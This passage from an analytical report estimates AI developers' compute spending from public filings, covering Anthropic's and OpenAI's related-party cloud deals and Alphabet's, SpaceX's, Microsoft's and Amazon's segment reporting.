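Both companies buy much of their computing from their own shareholders. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft made up about half of its total costs in 2025, and *OpenAI, adding it up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) treats them as related-party transactions. Zitron also obtained figures for Anthropic's spending at Amazon. *This is how much Anthropic and Cursor spend on Amazon Web Services* (OSnews) puts that spending at $2.66 billion for the first nine months of 2025. Growth rates in Anthropic's amended prospectus imply that all its compute and infrastructure cost about $4.4 billion in that period, so about 60% of that amount would have gone to Amazon.

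By October 2026 Amazon had invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and Google about $23 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Anthropic had promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036 and $114.5 billion with Google by 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity. Critics call these arrangements circular because Amazon and Google put money into Anthropic and get it back as customer payments.

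As with cloud credits, the developer records the full price of the computing as an expense, even if its supplier provided the money. Giving up part of the company in exchange for that money is a real cost.

A cloud company that owns shares in a developer may not charge it the market rate for computing. Suppose the cloud company pays $3 billion for shares worth $2.5 billion and overcharges the developer by $0.5 billion for computing. Neither side loses, but the developer's compute cost is overstated by $0.5 billion, and its valuation is also too high. A discount on computing in exchange for cheap shares would have the opposite effect. The published figures contain no evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI has done either, but a price agreed with a major shareholder is weaker evidence of the market rate than one agreed with an unrelated supplier.

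A developer's financing and computing can be part of the same deal. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, one agreement lets Anthropic borrow from Amazon as Amazon delivers computing capacity. The loans are convertible notes, which the lender can exchange for shares. Such notes became more valuable as Anthropic's value rose, so Anthropic had to record $72.4 billion of losses on them and similar instruments in the first half of 2026. These losses made up most of its $80.7 billion net loss and were unrelated to how much computing it used.

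Cloud companies also sell Claude to their own customers, keep a fee and pass the rest on to Anthropic. These sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Anthropic records the fees under sales and marketing, so the $2.38 billion it spent on serving excludes them. This makes sense for measuring compute, because the fees are a cost of selling Claude rather than running it.

When a cloud company sells Anthropic's models, Anthropic counts all the revenue and pays for the chips that run them. Before 2026, OpenAI counted only 20% of the revenue from Microsoft's sales of its models, and Microsoft paid for the chips. OpenAI's serving costs therefore look smaller than they would under Anthropic's arrangement. Epoch AI thinks the chips Microsoft paid for could equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. If OpenAI used half of its fleet for research and development, adding a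 quarter more chips for serving would lower the research and development share to 40%.

In newer deals, a separate company borrows money to buy chips, which it rents to Anthropic, and Broadcom, which helps make Google's chips, guarantees much of the debt. The first such deal raised $35 billion, and Broadcom announced another for $63 billion on the day of the prospectus. Anthropic's equipment leases with Broadcom come to about $161 billion of rent before interest. If accountants treat such leases as purchases, the interest will appear separately from operating costs, as it does at SpaceX, and Anthropic's compute expense will be a less complete measure of its compute spending.

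Anthropic's commitments, including its lease of SpaceX's chips, had reached a total of $900.9 billion by mid-November, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). They are of little help in dividing the cost between training models and running them. When Anthropic announced its Amazon deal, for example, it said the capacity was "to train and run Claude".

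### Do the ratios carry over to a diversified company?

The share of compute that goes to development varies too much to borrow.

| | Research and development share | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About 74% | Leaked figures, partly forecasts |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 50% to 62% | Two sources that disagree |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | At least 51% | Includes all internal use |
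| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least 66% | Includes all internal use |

OpenAI's share seems to have fallen while Anthropic's rose. Applying OpenAI's 2024 share to Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2025 would have given an estimate of $1.7 billion for development, but the subtraction gives $1.2 billion. A ratio this inaccurate between two companies in the same business is unlikely to be reliable for Alphabet or Meta.

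For a diversified company, it is also uncertain how much compute the AI laboratory has. Epoch AI estimated that Google DeepMind had about 1 million to 2.5 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. If 51% to 74% of that compute went to development, the development total would be between 0.5 million and 1.9 million. For Meta's laboratory, whose estimated range was 0.6 million to 1.6 million, the same shares give 0.3 million to 1.2 million.

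The share at such a company could also lie outside that range. A company that puts its model into a search engine or social network serves a huge number of people who pay nothing, so development could easily be less than half of its AI compute. Anthropic, by contrast, mostly serves paying customers and has been unable to meet some demand.

Research and development expense is an even worse guide. Compute made up around 61% of it at Anthropic in the first half of 2026 and 64% at OpenAI in 2024, if the estimates are right. But the invented company with $20 billion of research expense had only $3 billion of development compute, because most of its researchers worked on other things. Applying the specialists' ratios would give $12 billion to $13 billion, more than four times the actual amount.

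The dollar amounts also need adjusting, because Anthropic rents nearly all of its computing and its compute cost therefore includes its suppliers' profits. Its capital expenditure was only $482 million in the first half of 2026. If its suppliers charged twice their own costs, a group that owned its chips could have done the same work for about $3 billion instead of $5.93 billion.

The share of development compute used for final runs may apply better to diversified companies, since it depends on how researchers work and not on how many customers a company has. A diversified company's researchers also have to run experiments before they commit to a large run, so final runs probably use a minority of its development compute too. But all three companies behind that finding are specialists, and two of them spend far less than the leading laboratories.

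## How much can be read from the accounts of Alphabet and SpaceX?

Alphabet and SpaceX each report some of their AI costs separately from the rest of the business. Alphabet reports the costs it keeps at group level, which include the development of its general AI models. SpaceX reports an AI segment that combines xAI, the developer of Grok, with the social network X. Neither figure is the cost of developing frontier models, but Alphabet's is much closer to it.

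### The loss Alphabet reports at group level

Alphabet calls the costs it does not charge to any segment "Alphabet-level activities". These activities bring in almost no revenue, so their operating loss nearly equals their cost, apart from gains or losses on the hedging contracts that protect Alphabet's revenue from currency movements. The loss for 2025 was $16.76 billion, according to *Information about Segments and Geographic Areas*, the segment note in Alphabet's 2025 annual report. Excluding a hedging loss of $127 million gives a cost of $16.63 billion.

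| | Alphabet-level operating loss | Share of total costs | Capital expenditure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $9.2bn | 4.1% | $32.3bn |
| 2024 | $10.5bn | 4.4% | $52.5bn |
| 2025 | $16.8bn | 6.1% | $91.4bn |
| First half of 2025 | $6.4bn | 5.1% | $39.6bn |
| First half of 2026 | $11.2bn | 7.5% | $80.6bn |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Roughly $6bn to $9bn (estimate) | Roughly 7% to 10% | $51.4bn |

Total costs here are revenue minus operating income, so they include all operating costs, such as YouTube's payments to video makers and the salaries of Alphabet's lawyers. They grew by 23% between 2023 and 2025, while the Alphabet-level loss grew by 82%.

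Capital expenditure grew even faster than the Alphabet-level loss, which fell from 28% of capital expenditure in 2023 to 14% in the first half of 2026. Much of the new equipment is for cloud customers, and most of its cost has yet to reach the accounts as depreciation, so the lower percentage does not mean that Alphabet had become less interested in developing models.

The quarterly figures show a less steady rise. The loss was $5.9 billion in the last quarter of 2025, more than double the $2.8 billion of a year earlier, according to Alphabet's February results (Alphabet, 2026). It then stayed close to that level, at $5.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $5.8 billion in the second, even though capital expenditure rose from $35.7 billion to $44.9 billion between those two quarters. The totals are consistent with either a temporary levelling off in spending on model development or an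 unusual expense that inflated the loss at the end of 2025.

Anthropic's compute for training, research and internal use cost at least $5.9 billion in the first half of 2026. The Alphabet-level loss was less than twice that, which looks surprisingly small because it includes salaries and corporate overheads. The comparison is a poor guide to which company does more computing, however, since Anthropic's figure includes its suppliers' profits.

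### Estimating the third quarter of 2026

Press reports on the third quarter gave most of Alphabet's segment results but left out the Alphabet-level loss. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) puts operating income at $40.58 billion for the group and $11.12 billion for Google Cloud. Other Bets lost $2.05 billion, according to Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026). Subtracting the Cloud profit from the group total and adding back the Other Bets loss leaves a combined profit of roughly $31.5 billion for Google Services and Alphabet-level activities.

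Google Services had revenue of $96.3 billion. If its operating margin was 41.8%, as in the second quarter, its operating profit was about $40.3 billion and the Alphabet-level loss was about $8.8 billion. If the Alphabet-level loss instead stayed at the second quarter's $5.8 billion, Google Services' operating margin fell to 38.7%.

The margin may well have been lower. Alphabet recorded a $1.0 billion charge for two European fines that quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*), which would lower the margin by a percentage point if Google Services bore it. Each percentage point changes the estimated loss by about $1 billion, so the exact figure in Alphabet's segment table should replace this estimate where available.

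### Why the loss can be too high or too low

According to a footnote in Alphabet's results, Alphabet-level activities "primarily" reflect shared AI research and development. If "primarily" means more than half, shared AI research cost at least $5.6 billion in the first half of 2026. But the word has no fixed percentage, and the research spending includes employees' pay as well as computing.

The rest includes philanthropy, some finance, human resources and legal costs, and certain fines and settlements. Alphabet also records severance pay and the cost of giving up office space at group level. These items matter most in the early years of the table. Alphabet's *FAQs and General Information* explains that the company cut its workforce and offices in 2023 and 2024, and that it included the great majority of the resulting charges in Alphabet-level activities.

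Those charges came to about $3.9 billion in 2023. If $3.5 billion of them were in the Alphabet-level loss, the rest of that loss was only $5.7 billion. The increase to $16.8 billion in 2025 would then be nearly threefold, rather than the 82% that the published totals suggest, and redundancy payments would have made the growth in AI spending look smaller than it was.

Legal charges also add noise, because Alphabet can assign them to a segment or keep them at the Alphabet level. In the second quarter of 2026, it charged $1.5 billion of damages from a Swedish case to Google Services. If it had kept them at the Alphabet level, the loss reported there would have been about 25% larger that quarter, with no change in AI research.

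The loss also leaves out some AI work. Alphabet's definition covers only "certain" shared AI research and development, and the company charges some engineering directly to its segments. Work on adapting Gemini to Search could plausibly be in Google Services, while Waymo's driving software belongs to Other Bets. The computing that answers users' questions is also mostly a cost of the products they use, though this is serving rather than development.

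Spending on development compute can be more or less than the Alphabet-level loss, as an invented example shows. Both columns have the same $11.2 billion loss, most of it from shared AI research.

| | Much of the research cost is computing | Much of the research cost is pay |
|---|---|---|
| Development compute at group level | $7bn | $3bn |
| Pay of AI researchers | $3bn | $5bn |
| Legal, charitable and other corporate costs | $1.2bn | $3.2bn |
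| Alphabet-level loss | $11.2bn | $11.2bn |
| Development compute charged to segments | $5bn | $0.5bn |
| Total development compute | $12bn | $3.5bn |

Total spending on development compute is more likely to be below the loss than above it. Alphabet says its centralised research includes "developing the frontier models that serve our businesses", so most of the work on Gemini should be at group level. Total development compute could exceed the loss only if the segments bore more of it than the group spends on AI researchers, lawyers and charity combined. This is a judgement, however, and the accounting definition does not guarantee it.

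Alphabet's research and development expense is a partial check on the recent growth. In the first half of 2026 it was $7.9 billion higher than a year earlier, and $5.3 billion of the increase was employee compensation. Other research and development costs, including depreciation, energy and rented machines, rose by only about $2.6 billion across the whole company.

The Alphabet-level loss rose by $4.8 billion over the same period. If other parts of Alphabet did not cut their own research computing, at least $2.2 billion of that increase came from pay or from costs unrelated to research. But they may have cut it. If Search's researchers gave up chips to Gemini's, for example, Alphabet-level computing costs would rise while the company's total stayed the same. Even so, hiring and pay seem to explain much of an increase that at first looks like it came from computing.

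The price Alphabet charges its segments for computing is less of a problem. Alphabet allocates technical infrastructure to them "as a service cost", including depreciation, which suggests that it charges roughly what the chips cost and adds no profit. But it does not explain who pays for idle chips.

### How DeepMind's costs moved

Changes in Alphabet's organisation also affect the trend. Google bought DeepMind, a British AI laboratory, in 2014, and Alphabet later reported it as one of its Other Bets. From the first quarter of 2023, Alphabet reported DeepMind's costs at group level because the laboratory was working more closely with the rest of the company. It restated the earlier figures to match.

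In April 2023 Alphabet announced that it was merging DeepMind with Google Brain, an AI team that had been part of Google Services, and it reported the new Google DeepMind at group level from the second quarter. A year later it also moved teams in Google Research that built AI models out of Google Services. This time it applied the change from the second quarter of 2024 and did not restate earlier periods.

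Part of the increase in the Alphabet-level loss after each merger therefore came from moving existing researchers. If a team costing $1 billion a year had moved on 1 April 2024, it would have added $750 million to that year's loss and another $250 million to the increase in 2025, with no change in its spending. The move would have raised Google Services' reported profit by the same amounts.

The moves probably made the group-level figure more useful, because they brought more of the people and computing behind Gemini into one place. But the 2023 loss is a bad starting point for measuring growth, because it includes large redundancy costs and excludes the costs of some model developers who were moved in later. The redundancy costs make growth look smaller, while the missing developer costs make it look larger, and Alphabet has not published enough detail to correct for both. Comparing the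 first halves of 2025 and 2026 is safer, because both periods come after all three moves and the main redundancies.

### What DeepMind's British accounts measure

DeepMind Technologies Limited, the laboratory's British company, has to file its own accounts in the United Kingdom. These cover an AI laboratory with no advertising or cloud business, but its income comes from doing research for other Alphabet companies, so the accounts largely reflect what those companies agree to pay.

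DeepMind's British company increased its income from about £266 million in 2019 to £826 million in 2020, and went from a loss of £477 million to a profit of about £44 million. The improvement came mostly from larger payments within Alphabet rather than from many new customers, and costs grew only modestly. Some newspapers nevertheless treated it as a commercial turning point.

Such payments are normal under a contract research agreement. A profit shows only that the fee exceeded the costs, not that the research earned money or that the laboratory did more research.

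The costs in these accounts are more informative than the income, because they include salaries paid to actual employees. But they are a poor measure of computing, because they depend on whether another Alphabet company provides the chips and how much it charges.

The British company is also only part of Google DeepMind. The Google Brain researchers who joined in 2023 worked largely in the United States, and the merger did not make them employees of the British company. Its costs are therefore not the whole laboratory's. Adding them to the Alphabet-level loss would also be wrong, because Alphabet's consolidated accounts already include what the British subsidiary spends on outside suppliers and staff.

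DeepMind's accounts are most useful for tracking the number and pay of its British staff. Alphabet's group-level loss is a better starting point for estimating how much it spends on training Gemini, even though that loss also includes legal costs.

### Alphabet's capital expenditure now leaves out more of its chips

Alphabet does not publish capital expenditure by segment, and it says it does not use asset information to evaluate its segments. Outsiders therefore cannot subtract spending on chips for Google Cloud from the group's total capital expenditure. That total has also become a less complete record of the chips Alphabet buys and uses.

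Alphabet has begun selling complete TPU systems to customers who install them in their own buildings. It holds the parts and finished systems for these sales as inventory, so they do not count as capital expenditure. Its inventory rose from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $10.0 billion in June 2026, and IBTimes UK reported that further inventory for TPU sales reduced its cash flow in the third quarter.

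Rented chips are also missing. In June 2026 Alphabet signed a short-term lease with a fixed commitment of about $5.8 billion, due to start in the third quarter. Accountants call a lease short-term if it lasts no more than 12 months, so this one would cost at least $1.4 billion a quarter on average. The rent would increase the Alphabet-level loss by about 25% if Google DeepMind used all of the capacity, but would not change it if cloud customers did.

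Alphabet's commitments show how much capacity it may have later. Between June and September 2026, its purchase commitments rose from $811.0 billion to $924.4 billion, and its promised payments on leases that had not yet started rose from $85.2 billion to $130.5 billion. The purchase commitments cover chips and servers, but also electricity, video rights and goods for resale. Adding the commitments to a year's capital expenditure would count some equipment twice, once as a commitment and again when Alphabet takes delivery of it.

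Rijo also reports that Alphabet has given $98.5 billion of guarantees for other companies' data centres and power equipment, up from about $51 billion in June. Alphabet may never have to pay under them. But if a tenant defaults, some of these agreements let Alphabet take over the lease and either use the building or rent it out. Alphabet could then gain computing capacity that was never part of its capital expenditure.

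### What SpaceX's AI segment contains

Unlike Alphabet, SpaceX publishes capital expenditure for each segment. Its AI segment accounted for $12.7 billion of the group's $20.7 billion in 2025, or 61%. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, it accounted for $16.4 billion of $19.6 billion, or 84% (Sriram, 2026, *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*, Reuters).

This makes it easier to separate AI equipment from rockets and satellites than it would be at a company that runs everything in the same data centres. At SpaceX, the difficulty is separating the costs of different activities within the segment. X sells advertising and subscriptions, and needs servers, salespeople and moderators whether or not anyone is training Grok. The segment also includes Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX bought in 2026. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut,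 2026) lists Cursor, Grok and computing leases among the sources of the segment's growth.

Sriram reports that most of the revenue of SpaceX's AI segment now comes from renting out computing capacity to developers such as Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI. EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) puts the segment's third-quarter revenue at $7.56 billion, up from $813 million a year earlier. It adds that SpaceX has renamed the segment Super Intelligence and that the company's filing does not identify the customers' industries.

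"Most" implies rent of at least $3.8 billion. If X, Grok and everything else had earned the same $813 million as the year before, and Cursor had earned nothing, the rent would have been about $6.7 billion. Both assumptions surely understate what SpaceX's other AI products earned, so the rent was probably between these two figures.

The SpaceX segment has made large operating losses, and the company has warned that the segment needs sustained investment before it can be consistently profitable. A larger loss there could come from higher costs, lower rental income or lower advertising revenue from X in that quarter, whereas a larger group-level loss at Alphabet nearly always means higher costs.

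Another invented example, for one quarter, shows how misleading the loss can be.

| | No tenants | Tenants, same spending on Grok | Tenants, double the spending on Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing Grok | $2bn | $2bn | $4bn |
| Serving Grok and running X | $1bn | $1bn | $1bn |
| Providing chips to tenants | $0 | $2bn | $2bn |
| Total costs | $3bn | $5bn | $7bn |
| Advertising and subscriptions | $0.8bn | $0.8bn | $0.8bn |
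| Rent from tenants | $0 | $4bn | $4bn |
| Operating loss | $2.2bn | $0.2bn | $2.2bn |

When the tenants arrive, the loss almost disappears, although the company spends just as much on Grok. When the company then doubles its spending on Grok, the loss returns to its original level. A reader who looked only at the operating loss would conclude that development had nearly stopped in the second case and returned to normal in the third.

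SpaceX lost $541 million in the second quarter of 2026 and earned $4.4 billion in the third, according to Nairametrics' *SpaceX revenue jumps 161% to $14.58 billion* (2026). This improvement in the group's results is not evidence that training Grok became any cheaper.

### SpaceX's chips can train Claude

Anthropic's lease is the clearest reason not to treat SpaceX's chips as a measure of SpaceX's own training. The rent is $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, which is more than the AI segment's capital expenditure in 2025. If Anthropic paid the full rate throughout the third quarter, its rent was $3.75 billion, about half of the segment's revenue.

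The capital expenditure and depreciation stay in SpaceX's accounts, although Anthropic decides how the chips are used. A chip that SpaceX bought in 2025 to train Grok may be training Claude in 2026, and the original purchase would not show the change.

Before SpaceX had tenants, its spending on AI chips was at least a rough guide to the capacity available to xAI and X. The $12.7 billion for 2025 still shows how much the group was prepared to invest in AI that year. The $16.4 billion for the third quarter of 2026 is much harder to interpret, because some of the new equipment is presumably for tenants and SpaceX can move chips between tenants and its own researchers as contracts begin and end.

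As with cloud credits, adding SpaceX's AI costs to the compute costs of the developers that rent its chips would count those chips twice. The spending belongs with the developers, so it must be subtracted from SpaceX's figure.

That correction has to subtract the cost of providing the tenants' chips, not the rent the tenants pay. In the middle column of the invented example, the segment's total costs are $5 billion, made up of $2 billion for the tenants' chips and $3 billion for Grok and X. Subtracting the $4 billion of rent would leave only $1 billion for Grok and X. To make the correction, an outsider would need to know SpaceX's profit margin on the rent as well as its reported rental income.

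Electrical capacity could be another way to divide the chips. SpaceX had 1.7 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of September, according to Fakti.bg's *SpaceX beats expectations with $14.6 billion in revenue* (2026). If SpaceX also published how much of that its tenants had reserved, readers could see how much remained for Grok and X. The remainder would still combine training, serving and the social network, but would exclude the chips Anthropic uses.

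### The construction cost SpaceX deleted

A draft of SpaceX's prospectus included a construction cost of $2.7 million per megawatt, which the company later removed. At that price, the 1.7 gigawatts of capacity would cost about $4.6 billion to build. By comparison, SpaceX's AI segment spent $12.7 billion in 2025 and another $16.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, not counting the first half of that year.

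Some of the $29.1 billion paid for sites that were not yet running, and some may have been unrelated to data centres. Even so, the total is more than six times the construction cost of all the capacity in use, so the $2.7 million almost certainly covers buildings and power equipment but not the chips.

If the prospectus had kept the figure, investors could have estimated how much of the AI segment's spending went on buildings and how much on chips. This would have helped them forecast depreciation, since buildings last much longer than chips. They still could not have used the figure to separate spending on Grok from spending on Claude, because a megawatt of capacity costs the same to build whichever model is trained on it.

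Forecasts of SpaceX's capital expenditure also need care, because reports of them conflict. Fakti.bg reports that SpaceX's finance chief expected $35 billion to $40 billion in the fourth quarter of 2026 alone, while Sriram reports that the company expected spending to stay near the third quarter's $19.6 billion. The difference of nearly $20 billion is larger than Alphabet's group-level loss for 2025. The two accounts would agree if the larger range covered the second half of the year, which seems the likelier reading.

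### When Google rents from SpaceX

Google uses SpaceX's chips, which directly connects the two groups' accounts. Nairametrics mentions a reported $30 billion computing agreement between them. Alphabet did not name the supplier behind its $5.8 billion short-term lease in its June filing, so the lease may or may not be part of that agreement.

If Google DeepMind runs experiments on SpaceX's chips, the rent probably adds to the Alphabet-level loss, while the cost of the chips adds to SpaceX's AI capital expenditure.

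Alphabet also owns shares in SpaceX, and changes in their value have had a large effect on its profits. In the second quarter of 2026 it recorded $99.0 billion of net gains on shares, mainly from SpaceX and an unnamed private company. In the third quarter it recorded a net loss of $8.7 billion on its shareholdings. Neither amount affects the Alphabet-level loss, because Alphabet records investment gains and losses below operating income. Net income therefore cannot be used to judge what Alphabet spends on AI, even in a quarter when its AI investments are the main reason net income changed.

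## What can be seen at Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and the large Chinese groups?

Microsoft, Amazon and Meta charge the cost of model development to their ordinary segments, where it mixes with the cost of office software, online shops or virtual-reality headsets. Alphabet, by contrast, records most of its model development in a group-level loss. Alibaba and Tencent publish less detail, and ByteDance, a private company, does not publish full accounts.

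### Microsoft charges its training to the whole company

Until June 2026 Microsoft had three segments: one for office software and LinkedIn, one for cloud computing, and one for Windows, Xbox and search. In its annual report for the year to June, Microsoft says the operating expenses it divides among segments "primarily include those relating to our investments in AI infrastructure and training". It generally divides them in proportion to each segment's gross margin, which is revenue minus the cost of revenue.

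The office segment earned 51% of that year's gross margin, the cloud segment 35%, and the personal computing segment 14%. Because shared costs are allocated in these proportions, regardless of which segment used the chips, a shared training programme costing $1 billion would have added roughly $510 million, $350 million and $140 million to their respective expenses. The personal computing segment, which includes Windows and Xbox, would have been charged its share even if it never used the model. The segment results therefore can't be used to work out what the training cost.

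In September Microsoft (2026) announced that it would replace its three segments with two broader ones, "Agents and Infra" and "Devices and Consumer". Agents and Infra brought in $76.8 billion, or 83%, of the $92.3 billion of revenue in Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results. Microsoft now publishes Azure's revenue in dollars but no separate margin for it, according to eWeek's *Microsoft to Report Azure Revenue Quarterly, but Margins Remain Undisclosed*. It has also stopped reporting costs and margins for the three old segments, according to Techzine's *Microsoft will start disclosing Azure revenue*.

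The best upper limit on Microsoft's own development compute is its research and development expense, which was $35.6 billion in the year to June 2026. Microsoft says this figure includes "AI training and other infrastructure costs". It also includes the pay of the engineers who work on Windows, Excel and Xbox, so the limit is loose.

The expense rose by $3.1 billion over the year, which Microsoft attributes to computing capacity, AI staff, data and write-downs at Xbox. Development compute could have grown by more than $3.1 billion only if other research costs fell, which is possible because Microsoft's total headcount dropped by 2%.

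Microsoft does not allocate assets to segments and says it is "impracticable" to separate depreciation by segment. The new American rule on breaking down expenses will at least require it to disclose how much depreciation falls under research. The rule first applies to Microsoft's annual report for the year to June 2028, about six months after Alphabet's first breakdown.

### Microsoft's own models and the shared fleet

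Microsoft develops a family of models called MAI. On the July earnings call, Microsoft (2026) reported more than a dozen new MAI models, including its first reasoning model. According to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*, a summary of the October call, Microsoft wants its models to come close to the leading models within three to six months of their release, at a fraction of the training cost.

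By that description, MAI follows closely behind the frontier, so a strict definition of a frontier model might exclude its models. Microsoft can stay behind the frontier because it has rights to use OpenAI's models in its products.

Managers have described how they divide chips only in general terms. CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings* quotes chief executive Satya Nadella as saying in October 2025 that Microsoft turned some business away because it had to fund its "own R&D and model capability". In January 2026, finance chief Amy Hood ranked Microsoft's applications and researchers ahead of Azure, but she has never said what percentage each receives. In October 2025 she reported about half of the quarter's capital expenditure as a single category. According to Directions on Microsoft (2025), that category covers chips for Azure, for Microsoft's own applications and for research by its product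 teams, as well as replacements for old equipment.

Counting Microsoft's own chips would not help either. Its Maia 200 chip runs both OpenAI's models and MAI's, Microsoft said in July.

Even total capital expenditure has become harder to compare over time. From July 2026 Microsoft assumes that its data centres and offices will last 25 years instead of 15. Under American rules a lease generally counts as a finance lease if it covers most of the asset's life, and companies often set the threshold at 75%. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year one, so it becomes an operating lease, which Microsoft leaves out of capital expenditure.

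Hood therefore cut the forecast for calendar 2026 from roughly $190 billion to about $175 billion, although Microsoft's investment plans had not otherwise changed. Asianet Newsable's *MSFT Stock Gains 3% After-Hours As AI Demand Powers Q1 Cloud Revenue* reports capital expenditure of $45.2 billion for the September quarter, up 30%. Growth would probably have been faster under the old assumption.

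### OpenAI's losses in Microsoft's accounts

Microsoft owned about 25% of OpenAI in June 2026. It accounts for this stake using the equity method, under which an investor with significant influence records its share of the other company's profit or loss. Microsoft reports that share below operating income, so its research expense does not include OpenAI's spending.

Microsoft calculates its share of OpenAI's gains or losses in an unusual way, because its rights in a liquidation differ from its ownership percentage. At the end of each period, it works out what it would receive if OpenAI distributed its net assets at book value, and counts the change since the last calculation as its gain or loss.

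Microsoft recorded net losses from OpenAI of $1.5 billion in the year to June 2024 and $4.8 billion the year after, then a net gain of $6.5 billion in the year to June 2026. The gain came mainly from OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025, which reduced Microsoft's percentage stake but increased the value of its share of OpenAI's assets. These figures are therefore a poor measure of OpenAI's spending, which continued in the year Microsoft recorded a gain.

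Journalists have tried to work out OpenAI's losses from Microsoft's accounts. Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter* relays an estimate for the September quarter of 2025. Dividing the $3.1 billion that OpenAI took off Microsoft's net income by Microsoft's 27% stake gives the same figure.

That calculation uses an after-tax figure, $3.1 billion. In the year to June 2025, the loss was $4.8 billion before tax and $3.6 billion after it. At the same ratio, the quarter's pre-tax loss was about $4.1 billion, which would imply a loss of about $15 billion at OpenAI. The calculation also uses a 27% stake that dates from the October reorganisation, after the quarter had ended, and it divides losses by ownership, which the liquidation method does not do.

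A loss of either size would also be a poor guide to compute spending. OpenAI's audited costs and revenue for 2025 imply an operating loss of about $21 billion, or about $5 billion a quarter on average, so much of a quarterly loss of $11 billion or more would presumably have come from financial items.

### OpenAI's purchases are more informative

Microsoft has to disclose what it earns from OpenAI because OpenAI is a related party. It earned $24.1 billion in the year to June 2026, and $10 billion in the September quarter alone. Bishop (2026) notes in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that the quarterly figure was about 11% of Microsoft's revenue and more than Xbox brought in.

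Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026), which draws on TechCrunch, notes that Microsoft did not split the $10 billion it received from OpenAI that quarter between cloud services and its share of OpenAI's revenue. TechCrunch has reported that this share is 20%, though neither company has confirmed it. If OpenAI's revenue for the quarter had been $10 billion, for example, Microsoft's share would have been $2 billion, and the other $8 billion would have been for cloud services.

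The same adjustment changes an estimate of OpenAI's own spending. OpenAI classed $10.59 billion of the $17.2 billion it paid Microsoft in 2025, or 62%, as research and development. A fifth of OpenAI's revenue that year was about $2.6 billion. If the $17.2 billion includes that sum and the research figure does not, OpenAI's payments for computing were closer to $14.6 billion, and about 73% of them were for research and development.

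OpenAI's research payments in 2025 equalled about 30% of Microsoft's total research and development expense for the year to June 2026. Microsoft's data centres may well therefore have done more frontier development for OpenAI than for Microsoft's own team, but Microsoft's research expense covers only the company's own research.

Other evidence suggests that OpenAI dominates Microsoft's cloud sales to frontier developers. Hood said in July that nearly 90% of the year's $214 billion of cloud revenue came from customers other than frontier developers. That leaves a little over $21 billion for all frontier developers, which is close to the OpenAI total. Analysts at the investment bank Stifel, cited by Techzine, estimated that OpenAI accounted for about half of Azure's growth that year, which would be nearly $15 billion on the restated figures.

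### Amazon puts research and serving under one heading

Amazon reports two retail segments, North America and International, and a cloud segment, Amazon Web Services (AWS). It develops its own Nova models and Trainium AI chips, and supplies much of Anthropic's computing.

Amazon records the cost of running servers for customers under "technology and infrastructure", which also includes its research and development, rather than under cost of revenue. Spending on chips that serve AWS customers and on chips that train Nova therefore appears on the same line. The coming breakdown of expenses will not separate research from serving within that line, so it will be less useful for Amazon than for Alphabet or Microsoft.

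According to its annual reports, Amazon allocates technology costs to its segments by usage, and most fall in the North America and AWS segments. The cost of developing Nova is probably in one or both, since AWS sells Nova to cloud customers and the retail business uses AI in its shops and in the Alexa assistant.

Amazon is more open than Microsoft in one respect, because it publishes annual depreciation and additions to property and equipment for each segment. This distinguishes most of the data centres from the warehouses. But the AWS figures combine chips for Nova with chips for Anthropic and every other customer, and nobody outside Amazon can separate them.

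Outsiders can't tell from the type of chip whether Amazon is using it for its own models or a customer's. Amazon said in October 2025 that Anthropic was using a cluster of nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips. But the technical report on Amazon's own first Nova models lists Trainium chips, along with Nvidia's, among those used for training. Chief executive Andy Jassy has told analysts that Amazon sells new capacity as fast as it can install it, which is evidence of demand but not of how much Amazon keeps for its own researchers.

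### Stakes in Anthropic produce gains, not a share of its costs

Amazon and Google each own part of Anthropic, but neither records a share of Anthropic's losses as Microsoft does with OpenAI's. Amazon made much of its investment through convertible notes. While it holds a note, changes in the note's value don't affect its profit. When the note converts to non-voting preferred shares, Amazon includes the accumulated gain in profit. It then keeps the shares on its books at that value until Anthropic sells similar shares at a different price.

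In the September quarter of 2025, Amazon recorded a pre-tax paper gain of $9.5 billion on its investment in Anthropic. That was more than three times the $2.66 billion Anthropic had reportedly paid AWS for computing in the first nine months of the year.

Google's holding works similarly. It owned about 14% of Anthropic, with no voting rights, according to court documents reported in 2025. Alphabet reports gains in its filings on an unnamed private company, probably Anthropic. These gains depend mainly on the price new investors pay, and Anthropic's compute costs affect the gains only if they change that price.

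Microsoft holds both kinds of stake. It recorded a $3.2 billion gain on Anthropic in the June quarter of 2026, according to its July call, although Anthropic made an operating loss over the first half of the year. Once Anthropic's shares are publicly traded, its investors will generally have to revalue ordinary shareholdings every quarter, which will make the investors' profits more volatile but no more informative about training.

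Amazon's cloud revenue from Anthropic would be far more useful, but investors without significant influence over a company generally don't have to disclose their revenue from it. The best figures for Anthropic's purchases from Amazon have come from leaks and Anthropic's prospectus.

### Why Meta's laboratory has no segment

Meta reports two segments. Family of Apps includes Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and Reality Labs makes headsets and smart glasses. Neither explicitly includes Meta's AI laboratory, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

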